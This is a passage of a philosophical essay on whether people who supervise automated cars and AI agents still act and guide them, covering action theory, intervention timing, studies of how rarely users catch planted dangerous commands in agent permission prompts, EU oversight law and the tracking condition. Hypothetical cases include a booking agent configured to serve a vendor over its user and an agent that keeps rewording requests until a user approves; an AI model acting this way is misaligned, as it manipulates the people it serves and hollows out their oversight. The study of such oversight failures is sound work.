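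When the device works as intended, most people would surely say that he is closing his hand. Like the neurophysiologist, the software reads what he is trying to do and stimulates his muscles to match, but it plays no part in deciding whether the hand should close. Bishop's conditions imply the same, because the feedback goes to the man and there is no second mind to receive it.

Now take a system that does its own correcting. The car's software constantly receives data about the lane and the traffic, and much of this never reaches the woman. If the software has no mental processes, feedback that stops inside it has reached nobody, and "if to anyone's" raises no obstacle. If the software is an agent and the feedback stops with it, it occupies the neurophysiologist's position and the woman's chain is deviant. Extending Bishop's fourth condition to supervised systems therefore gives these results:

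| Who receives the feedback | If the system is not an agent | If the system is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor only | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| System only | Satisfied | Violated |
| Both | Satisfied | Satisfied on the literal reading, violated on the strict one |
| Neither | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The system's nature affects the verdict only when the system receives feedback. A system that corrects its own course always receives feedback, so the argument makes the verdict depend on whether such a system is an agent, which is a large question in its own right.

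This result is uncomfortable because Bishop introduced his feedback condition to explain how a person loses control. If two cars behave identically but only one has an agent in its software, the woman sees the same road from both and can respond in the same ways, so she has the same control in both. Worse, if she falls asleep in the car without an agent, she still satisfies the condition, because no one else receives the feedback she is missing.

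The sleeping passenger shows that the condition can establish at most that somebody else is steering, not that a particular person is. A taxi passenger did not drive to the station, because the taxi driver did. A passenger asleep in an automated car whose system is not an agent did not drive there either, but that is because she was not steering, and perhaps nobody was. So if the system is not an agent, the action can't be attributed to it instead of the supervisor, but it still has to be shown that the action is hers.

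### Basic actions and longer chains

Someone might object that the argument misuses Bishop, whose conditions define only basic actions. The woman met those conditions when she pressed start, whatever the car turns out to be, because feedback from her finger returned to her own brain. The definition does not cover her arrival at the station.

This objection is correct but limited. Aguilar makes the same distinction between a chain that uses a second agent to produce the first agent's own bodily movement and a chain that starts with one person's basic action and ends with another's. The second, longer kind is common and usually innocent. Suppose a man orders flowers for his mother, and a florist chooses the van, finds the address and delivers them. The chain runs through the florist's intentions, and only the florist gets feedback along the way. The son still gets the flowers to his mother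 on purpose, and nobody thinks the causal chain is deviant.

But the son did not deliver them. This suggests a narrower conclusion that survives the objection. If the car's software is an agent that decides on the steering and regulates it, the woman may still have got herself to the station intentionally, but she can no longer say that she drove, because driving consists largely of steering and the software did that. Similarly, the office worker got her flight changed, even if the agent changed it. A judge should therefore settle which description of the action is in dispute before looking for deviance.

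The original condition still applies directly to some interfaces. Steinert and colleagues classify what people do through a brain-computer interface as non-basic, since the user moves the device by performing a mental action, such as imagining a movement. Reaching for a glass with a prosthetic arm is therefore a non-basic action, although reaching with a natural arm is a basic one. This classification fits interfaces whose users have to learn a mental trick, but it fits less well when the device decodes the intention itself. In one experiment they describe, researchers decoded a tetraplegic person's intention to make a whole movement, such as picking up a bottle, and a robotic arm carried it out. It is hard to name anything else that the person did first. If there is a basic action here, the software is part of it, and whether the software is an agent matters as Bishop's condition implies.

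### Devices that carry out someone else's intentions

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, gives a reason to doubt that non-agent systems are as harmless as they have looked so far. He imagines that a malicious neurosurgeon has implanted a device in someone's brain. The device is not an agent, but the surgeon has programmed it to carry out the person's intentions when they agree with the surgeon's own. Buckareff holds that the chain from the person's intention to the result is still deviant, because the device is implementing the surgeon's intentions by proxy.

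He contrasts this with a reliable prosthesis that takes over from damaged pathways in a man's brain and enables him to make decisions. The prosthesis works as a part of him. Neither device has intentions or is an agent, so the difference between them is whose purposes they serve.

A vendor earns a commission from one airline and has configured its booking agent to book only that airline's flights. The office worker asks for the cheapest flight, which today is with that airline, and the agent books it. She got what she asked for, and the software may well have no mind. But the agent carried out her intention only because it coincided with the vendor's. If a competitor had offered the cheapest flight, the agent would not have booked it.

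A designer's intention does not always break the chain. If it did, nobody would ever do anything with a manufactured tool. The car's makers also intended it to behave in certain ways, but they meant it to go wherever the passenger asks, so they left the outcome to her. Buckareff makes a similar allowance for human intermediaries. If neuroscientists had pledged always to help a man achieve his goals, whatever they themselves wanted, they would be like the prosthesis and would share responsibility with him for the result.

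This allowance is hard to reconcile with a remark of Bishop's that Buckareff also quotes with approval. Bishop held that the patient's movements remain wholly up to the neurophysiologist even if he adopts a general policy of matching her intentions. A pledge is firmer than a policy, but a person can still break it. The same doubt arises about an AI agent that nearly always follows instructions but can refuse them. A practical test is what the intermediary would have done if the supervisor had wanted something that it, or its designer, did not want. In the commission case, the answer counts heavily against calling the booking the supervisor's doing.

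Buckareff regards outside influence as especially damaging when the agent is not knowingly cooperating with the other party. But an office worker who knows that the tool sells only one airline's tickets and uses it anyway has made that limit part of her own plan.

### When the system shapes the intention

AI systems also influence what people intend, although the discussion so far has treated the supervisor's intention as fixed and looked for problems only between it and the result. The booking agent chooses which flights to show, and the car may suggest a different route. If the system helped to form the intention, a reliable link between that intention and the result is weaker evidence of human control than it seems.

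Buckareff's main argument concerns an extreme version of this. Derk Pereboom imagined a Professor Plum who is about to consider whether to murder a Ms White. Just before he begins, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which ensures that he decides to kill her when he otherwise would not have. Pereboom used the case to argue about free will, and assumed that Plum makes a decision, though not a free one. Buckareff denies that Plum makes the decision at all.

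For Buckareff, an exercise of intentional agency must begin with an intention that the agent acquires from within, in response to reasons. The agent must then guide the process, through her own capacity to respond to reasons and circumstances, until she has carried out that intention. Plum meets the first condition, because he himself forms the intention to make up his mind. But the neuroscientists guide what follows. The path from his intention to his decision runs through their intentions, just as the path to the patient's arm movement runs through the neurophysiologist's.

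Pereboom would object that passing influences affect our reasoning all the time without destroying our agency. News that the home team has lost, for example, can make a person less generous for an hour. Buckareff replies that nobody arranged the loss to produce a particular decision, and that the disappointed fan still deliberates for himself. He adds that it does not matter whether the manipulation guarantees the decision or only makes it more likely.

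The reply works better for some manipulators than for others. Buckareff argues that any feedback in the process returns to the neuroscientists, which would be true of a team that monitored Plum's thoughts and kept adjusting them. But in Pereboom's story, they press a button once, before Plum starts deliberating. He then weighs his reasons with a stronger bias than usual, and nothing in the story requires them to correct him along the way. It seems more natural to say that they changed Plum before he decided than that they guided his deciding. If so, he did decide, and the manipulation undermines only his responsibility.

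The argument would apply most directly to a supervisor whose brain the system could alter. Steinert and colleagues mention "closed-loop" devices, which both read from the brain and stimulate it. One such device, for treating depression, would monitor a patient's mood and adjust it by stimulating the brain's reward centre. If such a device also carried out its user's decisions, someone would have to examine whether it had steered her towards them.

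Buckareff confines his argument to direct manipulation, whereas most AI systems influence people by showing them words and prices. The office worker reads the list, compares the flights and picks the one at 14:10. Even if the list was slanted, she responded to reasons through her own capacities, so she chose that flight. The slant affects under which descriptions her choice was intentional. If the agent left out a cheaper flight, she intentionally booked the 14:10 but did not intentionally pay more than she had to.

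A harder case would be an agent that needs her approval, observes how she responds and keeps rewording its request until she clicks "yes". The system is now using feedback from her decisions to fit her intention to its plan. She can still refuse each time, so the click remains her action, but it is weak evidence that the plan was ever hers. Judging such a case requires knowing what she wanted before the first request, what the agent showed her and how many times it asked.

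## Whether standing ready to intervene counts as guiding

Even if the woman's intention led to her arrival in an acceptable way, she didn't touch the car for twenty minutes. Most supervisors spend most of their time this way, because they use the system to do the work for them. The second test therefore depends on whether a person can guide behaviour just by standing ready to correct it.

### The driver who coasts downhill

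Harry Frankfurt's 1978 paper makes the best case that readiness to intervene is enough for guidance. In his example, a car is rolling downhill under gravity alone, and the driver never touches the controls because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. Frankfurt held that the car may still be moving under the driver's guidance, provided that he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so "more or less effectively".

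The example supports a general point about behaviour. Someone who reaches for a cup has still reached for it even if the mechanisms that would correct her arm never have to act. For Frankfurt, this depends on whether they would have corrected the movement if it had started to go wrong.

Di Nucci adds a reason why guidance has to include this passive kind of control. If controlling something always meant doing something, and doing something meant controlling one's movements, the definition of action would be circular. A theory that explains action by control therefore needs a form of control that a person can have without exercising it.

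### Whether readiness needs an intention

Alfred Mele argued in 1997 that the coasting driver, whom he calls Al, does not threaten the causal theory. Al could not be satisfied with the car's speed and direction unless he wanted or intended something about how it moved. So it is natural to say that he coasts because he wants to, and to read "because" causally. In a normal case, if Al had not wanted to coast, he would have braked or steered.

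Di Nucci replies that this shows only that Al might have had such an intention. He may intend only to get home. Coasting doesn't interfere with that, so he leaves the car alone, and his behaviour makes sense without any intention to coast. A general intention to get home would not satisfy a strict causal theorist, because on Davidson's account the belief that explains an action has to be about that action, and Al's belief may be only that driving will get him home.

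Di Nucci also borrows an argument from Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who sees a child drowning and does not jump in. Sartorio holds that he stays on the bank because he never forms the intention to jump. Even if he also intends not to jump, she argues, that intention does not explain why he stays. If coasting is likewise a failure to brake or steer, then Al coasts because he lacks the intention to do either, and the causal theorist has no mental state to cite as the cause.

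The first reply is better. The problem with the second is that nobody would say the bystander drowned the child, only that he let the child drown. If the coasting driver is like the bystander, he let the car roll, and a further argument is needed to show that the rolling was his action. Di Nucci accepts that a full theory would have to show that guidance is sufficient for action as well as necessary, but he does not try to provide such a theory.

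The two philosophers' views are closer than they seem when used to judge supervisors. Di Nucci allows that Al may need some intention, such as getting home, to step in when something threatens that goal. On either view, Al has a purpose that the car's movement could frustrate. The woman also had one, because she wanted to reach the station safely. But someone who a year ago gave an AI agent standing permission to rebook flights, and has since forgotten about it, may have no current purpose that would prompt her to step in.

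### What does the guiding

Causal theorists reply to Frankfurt that an intention can keep guiding a movement while it unfolds. In Bishop's version, the intention is part of a servosystem, a mechanism that uses feedback to keep its output on target, as a thermostat does.

In *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, Aguilar (2020) finds two gaps in this answer. One concerns what does the guiding. Something has to receive the feedback, work out a correction and send it back, and a single intention can't do all that. If a part of the servosystem does it, the same question arises about that part. Bishop sometimes attributes this work to the agent's "central mental processes" but hardly explains what they are.

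The other gap concerns which behaviour the intention guides. A causal theorist normally identifies the action as the event that matches the content of the intention. But far too many events match if the content is loose, and every small correction departs from it if it is exact. Supervision makes this problem worse, because the woman's plan left nearly everything about the drive open. She was ready to correct only what she would have recognised as going wrong, such as a missed exit or a dangerous gap, and most of the car's lane choices would not have seemed wrong to her.

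Aguilar still thinks the critics of causal theories are worse off, because without some mechanism connecting the agent to the movement, they can't explain how anyone guides anything. For someone judging a case, this means that a claim that the supervisor "was ready" has to be backed by facts about where she was looking, what information reached her and which controls worked.

Aguilar also mentions ballistic actions, such as very fast movements, which the agent can't alter once they have started. A task given to an AI agent is similar in this respect if nobody can reach or interrupt the AI while it works, even if the task takes all night.

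### The intervener and the driving instructor

In 1969 Frankfurt published a different example, meant to show that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided. A man called Black wants Jones to do something. Black watches him closely and will make him do it only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

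Black is prepared and able to intervene, and he wants what is happening. He seems to meet both requirements that Frankfurt set for the coasting driver nine years later. Yet Jones's action is not Black's, so being willing and able to intervene cannot be enough to guide an action.

Fischer and Ravizza describe a learner, Sally, who turns right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor is content with the turn, but if she had started to go anywhere else, he would have used his own controls to take the car to the right. They hold that Sally has guidance control of the turn, because her own steering takes the car right. She lacks regulative control, which also requires the power to take the car somewhere else. Nobody would say that the instructor made the turn, but he has standby control, the power to intervene in behaviour that one is not currently steering.

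The instructor may be more alert than the coasting driver and better placed to act, but the two cases differ in what keeps the car on course. Gravity moves the coasting car but doesn't steer it, so if a gust pushes it sideways, only the driver can correct it. In the dual-control car, Sally is already making the corrections, and the instructor is there in case hers fail.

By this measure the woman mostly resembles the instructor. The software dealt with the side wind and the lorry, and she was there in case it didn't. The cases differ in that Sally is an agent and the software may not be. But even if no other agent was steering, it would not follow that the woman was, any more than it would for a passenger asleep in an automated car.

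A person who is setting the course is still steering when a machine makes small corrections within it, as a lane-keeping system does, but this machine was also choosing the lanes.

The answer can differ from one feature of the drive to another. Suppose she had set the speed to 90 km/h and was happy with it. If that had come to feel too fast for the rain and the software would not have slowed down, only she would have lowered the speed. For the set speed, she was in the coasting driver's position, and it is fair to say that she guided it. The office worker is in a similar position with her agent's choice of flight if she follows it closely enough to change it, but not with a misspelt name on the airline's form that the agent corrects itself. So for each feature, a judge can ask who would have corrected it first if it had drifted from what the supervisor wanted.

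### What readiness requires

Being first in line to correct something is not enough if the supervisor wasn't ready to do it. Di Nucci suggests that the capacity to intervene may be a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. Philosophers who take this view also discuss masked dispositions. A glass in thick packaging is still fragile, but it will survive a fall. Similarly, a competent driver absorbed in her phone still has the general ability to correct the car, but her distraction masks it.

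Attention is no use without feedback on the feature that matters. A progress bar shows the office worker that her booking is moving along, but not that the date is wrong.

The supervisor must also be able to change what the system does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the rejected step can still run, from an effective gate, where the reviewer's decision changes what can happen next. A supervisor whose "reject" button only writes to a log has no control, however carefully she reads.

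Even with a working stop button, a supervisor has less control than Frankfurt's driver. In Frankfurt's definition, the corrections tend to ensure that the behaviour is completed, but stopping the car leaves the trip unfinished. A supervisor who can only veto can affect whether the behaviour continues, but not how it is carried out.

The cases compare as follows, assuming that each person wants what is happening:

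| Case | Watching? | Able to correct it? | Who corrects first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting driver | Yes | Yes | The driver | Guides |
| Black | Yes | Yes | Jones | Standby control |
| Driving instructor | Yes | Yes | The learner | Standby control |
| The woman, set speed | Yes | Yes | The woman | Guides |
| The woman, position in the lane | Yes | If there is time | The software | Standby control at most |
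| The woman asleep | No | No | The software | Neither |

### Whether there was time

Time is often what makes a supervisor's power unreal. She can correct the behaviour only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time left

The time left to intervene runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment when a correction would still prevent the harm. With a car, that moment comes well before the collision, because braking takes distance.

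Suppose the woman's car is following a van at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The van changes lane and reveals a broken-down car 100 metres ahead, which the software fails to recognise. Without braking, she would hit it in 4 seconds. Braking hard at 8 metres per second squared, she needs 25² / (2 × 8) = 39 metres to stop the car, so she must start within the first 61 metres. She therefore has 61 / 25 = 2.4 seconds to start braking.

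If she needs a second to notice the broken-down car, half a second to decide and half a second to reach the pedal, she brakes after 2 seconds and stops 11 metres short of it. If she spends one more second assuming that the software has seen the obstacle, she brakes with only 25 metres left and hits it at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. She is awake, looking ahead and willing to act in both cases, but in the second her trust in the system leaves her too little distance to stop.

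The swerve towards the cyclist would leave her even less time. If the cyclist is 1.5 metres to the side and the car moves sideways at 1 metre per second, it reaches him in 1.5 seconds. She needs at least 2 seconds to intervene, so she had no effective control over that swerve, even if she guided the rest of the trip. Whether she should have let the car get into that position is a question about her responsibility.

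The same calculation applies to an AI agent. Suppose the booking agent reports that it has found a flight and pays for a non-refundable ticket 6 seconds later. The office worker needs 11 seconds to stop it: 5 to read the message, 4 to see that the date is wrong and decide to intervene, and 2 to find the stop button. The payment therefore goes through while she is still deciding. If the airline allowed free cancellation, she could undo the purchase the next morning and get her money back, but she still would not have guided the purchase.

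If the agent waits for her approval before paying, she passes the time test however slowly she reads. Whether she counts as guiding the agent then depends entirely on whether she reads at all.

### How well people supervise cars

The extra second of misplaced trust is realistic. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, despite these reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits.

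A camera pointed at those drivers would have shown them paying attention, but they did not understand that the car depended on them. Looking at the road is therefore weaker evidence of readiness than it seems.

Reaction times also vary too much for an average to settle an individual case. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control when the car prompted them in non-emergency conditions. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and their responses were slower and more variable when they had been reading a newspaper. People react faster in an emergency, so these times would overstate the delay before a crash. The spread still matters, because a 7-second handover will be long enough for many drivers but too short for some.

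People get worse at noticing rare events when they watch for long periods. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer moving round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a good automated system is much the same task, because the supervisor has to notice a rare but important event after long stretches in which nothing happens.

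### How people approve and interrupt AI agents

A supervisor can guide without intervening, so records of normal use can't easily distinguish a satisfied supervisor from an absent one. Planting an error is a better test. The AI company Anthropic did this with its coding agent, Claude Code, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study, which had 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

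The testers had unlimited time, could see the command and had a working button to stop it, but most of them still failed to do so. An approval in a log is therefore poor evidence that the person who gave it was guiding anything. The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic also had a reason to favor a low catch rate, since it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers' catch rate was 13.6%, so even a large upward correction would not make it reassuring.

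In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless, but the contrast with plans suggests that users exercise judgement over what the agent is going to do and much less over each command that carries it out. An office worker who argues with her agent about the itinerary and then clicks through the remaining prompts has guided the choice of flight, but probably not each click the agent makes to book it.

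Many users now see few of these prompts. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, falling back to manual approval when the check keeps blocking the agent. The person now serves as a backup to another machine in correcting the agent, which makes her more like the instructor than the coasting driver.

Users had already been moving in this direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) The most common reason for interrupting,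 at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and concludes that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which is almost Frankfurt's condition. The figures are consistent with supervisors meeting that condition, but don't establish that they do. An interruption is good evidence that someone was watching during that turn. In the other 91% of turns, the supervisor may have been content with what she saw, or she may not have been watching.

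Turn length also matters. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, so someone who checks the screen once a minute will often find the work already finished. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026, and few people will watch closely for that long. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users stopped it. These questions help, but a supervisor who waits for them is relying on the system to detect problems first. All of these data come from one company's product, which people use mainly for programming, and Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping.

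### Reading a sample of the steps

A supervisor who can't check every step may read some of them. Suppose an agent takes 600 steps, 3 of which contain errors. She reads a random 10% of the steps and spots 80% of the errors that she reads. The number she can expect to catch is

3 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.24

A careful reader has an 8% chance of catching each of the three errors. If the chances are independent, the probability that she misses all three is 0.92³, or about 78%. Even though she read conscientiously, it would be hard to say she could intervene "more or less effectively".

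Reading more steps can mean catching fewer errors. If she reads all 600 but her attention fades and her catch rate falls to the 5% that Anthropic's testers showed late in their sessions, she can expect to catch 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 errors, a worse result from ten times the reading. Choosing which steps to read can help much more. If 30 of the steps are hard to reverse and all three errors are among them, she can expect to catch 3 × 0.80 = 2.4 errors by carefully reading just those 30.

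These sums can overstate how many errors she catches, for two reasons. They count an error as caught even if she reads about it after the damage is done, so a judge should include only the steps she read in time. They also treat every error as visible in a single step. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent's low-stakes actions can add up to serious harm, and that a supervisor who waits for an overall pattern may see it too late.

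Frankfurt gave no figure for how effective an intervention has to be, and any cut-off would be arbitrary. But 2.4 out of 3 and 0.24 out of 3 are far enough apart that most disputes will not depend on the exact cut-off.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As of December 2026, this requirement does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers. Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement.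 An agent that rebooks flights would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
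- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

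This covers much of what readiness requires, including feedback and working controls. It is weaker on attention, because being aware of over-reliance does not prevent it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own bias. A regulator could at least measure whether overseers catch planted errors, like those in Anthropic's study.

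The article also mainly addresses the design of the system, so compliance would show what an overseer was able to do, not what she did. It sets no time limit. A regulator could cite the word "effectively" to object to a stop button that nobody could reach before the harm occurred, but someone would still have to work out how many seconds the overseer needed and how many she had.

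## Whether the system follows human reasons: the tracking condition

The woman in the car could not have stopped the swerve towards the cyclist in time. For most of the trip, though, the car was doing what she wanted, and it would probably still have done so if the road had been different. That is also a kind of control, and it depends on how the system behaves in varied conditions, not on how fast she can reach the brake. The tracking condition is an attempt to define this control by requiring the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts.

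Even if the car would have followed her reasons whatever they were, what it did was not necessarily her doing. The tracking condition is still useful for other purposes.

### Nozick's conditionals

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief, but they give a counterexample adapted from Jonathan Dancy. A television viewer sees Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster fills the gap with last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and switches off, sure that Federer is champion. The real match then resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know that Federer won.

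On Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. if P were false, S would not believe it;
4. if P were true, S would believe it.

The viewer fails the third condition because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick meant the fourth to cover nearby situations in which P is still true but other things have changed, so it requires more than that P is true and S believes it. Someone fails it if she believes a true report but would have dropped the belief if a false denial had reached her.

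Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the two conditionals to machines. Suppose an officer relies on a targeting system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system satisfies the conditionals if it would report children when they were present and would not report any when they were absent. Systems that work with probabilities can also pass if they are reliable enough for their purpose, and the reliability required must depend on the stakes. Missing one child in a hundred is tolerable in software that sorts family photographs but not in a weapon.

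### Following the facts and following the reasons

The weapon must both detect the relevant facts and respond to the officer's reasons, such as her reason not to harm children. It could detect the children perfectly and fire anyway, or be designed to follow an order to spare children but fail to recognise them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore ask for "dual" tracking. If the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the system would have to detect this, and if that changed what the officer had reason to do, its behaviour would have to change too.

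A record of success doesn't prove either kind of tracking. Their example is a machine-learning system that learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies and labelled every new picture correctly. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the husky pictures did not. The system had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that has stopped at every red light for a month may only have been copying the car in front. To know whether it tracks traffic lights, someone has to see what it does at a red light with no other cars around.

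A system that does its job well without tracking is, in their terms, under causal control but not rational control. They compare it to a person acting under the influence of a drug or a phobia. The person's behaviour comes from a human mind, but it would have been the same even if there had been good reasons to behave otherwise.

### Proximal and distal reasons

Any movement of the car can respond to many reasons at once. It steers right because the woman wants to leave the motorway, because she is going to the station, and because she has promised to be at a meeting. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ordering such reasons on a proximity scale. Simple intentions about the movement itself, such as steering right or braking, are at the near, or proximal, end. Plans come next, followed by values and social norms such as the law. Drivers typically hold the proximal reasons, and governments hold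 some of the most distal ones.

A reason's distance on the scale depends on both time and complexity, and only the relative order of reasons matters. Someone on Earth who steers a rover on Mars around a crater may have to wait 14 minutes for it to respond, but the intention to steer away is still the most proximal of the reasons involved.

A system can respond well to reasons at one end of the scale and badly to those at the other. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing its path, and the driver died. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car was highly responsive to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car failed to serve that intention twice. It did not slow down and pull over when he ignored repeated prompts to stay alert, and its sensors later did not recognise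 the lorry. They conclude that better automation can increase human control by serving people's plans more reliably. That is true in their sense of control, which is different from driving the car.

To show how an engineer might use the scale, they offer two rules:

1. respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one;
2. respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

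Taken literally, the first rule gives bad results. If the woman brakes for a dog and so risks missing her train, her intention to brake conflicts with her more distal plan to catch the train, so under the rule the car should ignore the brake. The rule works better when applied starting with the most distal reasons. The norm of driving with care then overrides the plan to be on time, so the plan no longer prevents the car from braking. But a more distal reason isn't always weightier, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other policies are possible.

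Two fictional drivers illustrate the rules. Lucy is steering by hand in thick fog when her car swerves round a wreck she can't see, overriding her intention to go straight on in favour of her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck and wants to drive past, although he knows he ought to help. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and offer assistance, because the law requires it.

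John's car satisfies the tracking condition if the legal duty to rescue is the relevant reason, though Mecacci and Santoni de Sio are not recommending such cars. It would still be absurd to say that John stopped to help, because the human reasons the car followed were not his, even though he was in the driving seat.

### The secretary agent

When a car fails to track a distal reason, the result is often a visible event such as a crash. An AI agent's failures may never produce such an event. Baum and colleagues describe how the research head's secretary agent could go wrong over an ordinary week. It declines meetings on her behalf, and each refusal is defensible, because the slot is taken, the topic is peripheral or she doesn't know the person. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked their appointments, so the refusals fall disproportionately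 on students. She regards supervising them as a central duty and would reject the pattern if she saw it.

The pattern can be hard to notice. Suppose 10 students and 40 other people ask for a meeting, and the agent declines 8 of the students (80%) and 12 of the others (30%). If she checks 5 of the 20 refusals at random, she can expect to find 2 that went to students, and both will look reasonable. The agent still fails the tracking condition, because it would have sent the same refusals if she had cared nothing about supervision.

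The same thing can happen with confidential work. The agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asked for it and can use it. After half a dozen such favours, the manuscript is circulating more widely than she would have allowed.

Baum and colleagues propose that she guide the agent through a "normative agenda", a documented set of conditions that she fixes before it starts work. It has four kinds of content:

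- purposes, including which comes first when they conflict;
- authorisation boundaries, which limit the actions, data and people that the agent may involve;
- considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her commitment to her students;
- escalation triggers, which are conditions for handing a matter back to her.

In the invented week, a trigger that sent her every student request after the third refusal would have left her five of the eight to decide.

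Nobody can write such an agenda completely in advance, and Baum and colleagues don't expect her to. She sets it, lets the agent run, inspects patterns across many decisions and revises the text. She will often discover a commitment she had never thought to write down. She can also test a draft on simulated mail. Revisions have to take effect quickly, because if each one required retraining the model, next week's refusals would still follow the old version.

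The proposal is sensible, but a written agenda is only a statement of her reasons. Baum and colleagues accept this, and hold that the agenda counts as oversight only if the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda changes. The link between her reasons and the agent's behaviour can break if she leaves something out, the software doesn't turn her text into anything the agent can use, the agent ignores it, or nobody reads the records. They also concede that agendas and inspection reports can create an illusion of control, which their safeguards make easier to detect but don't prevent.

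Even an agenda that works isn't guidance in Frankfurt's sense, because the supervisor writes it before the behaviour begins. She comes closer to guiding the behaviour when a trigger sends a decision back to her while the system is acting.

### Whose reasons, and of what kind

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track, so long as they are human. A system can meet it by following the reasons of its designers or the legislature even when it doesn't follow those of its operator. The word "relevant" also calls for a moral judgement, so two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given car meets it. These problems are less serious than they seem, provided that whoever applies the definition first names the person and the reason. Evidence can support or refute the claim that the car tracked the woman's wish to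 arrive safely, but the claim that it tracked human reasons is too vague to test.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds a further ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and on Davidson's account it is a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Both kinds occur at every point on the proximity scale, since people can be wrong about their plans as well as their next move.

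Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control should track normative reasons, because the idea's appeal comes from theories of responsibility that are concerned with those reasons. Writers on the subject usually speak of intentions and plans, as though the system should track what motivates people. But a drug addict who can't resist responds to motivating reasons, acting on a desire for the drug and a belief about how to satisfy it. The addict lacks the ability to respond to the fact that stopping would make for a better life.

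This is convincing as an account of responsibility, but it makes tracking less suitable as a test of action. If the woman's train has been cancelled and she doesn't know, she no longer has a normative reason to go to the station, but she is still intentionally going there. A car that tracked only normative reasons might turn round and take her home, which could be the better outcome but would not be her action.

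Veluwenkamp then raises a difficulty for his own reading. Some reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they are reasons for anyone. If a visit would make somebody happy, that is a reason for whoever can make it. Others are agent-relative, such as a reason to visit a woman because she is one's own mother. Classical utilitarianism treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral. His argument runs as follows:

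1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that part, because the operator's reasons are also the designer's and everyone else's.
4. So meaningful human control is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

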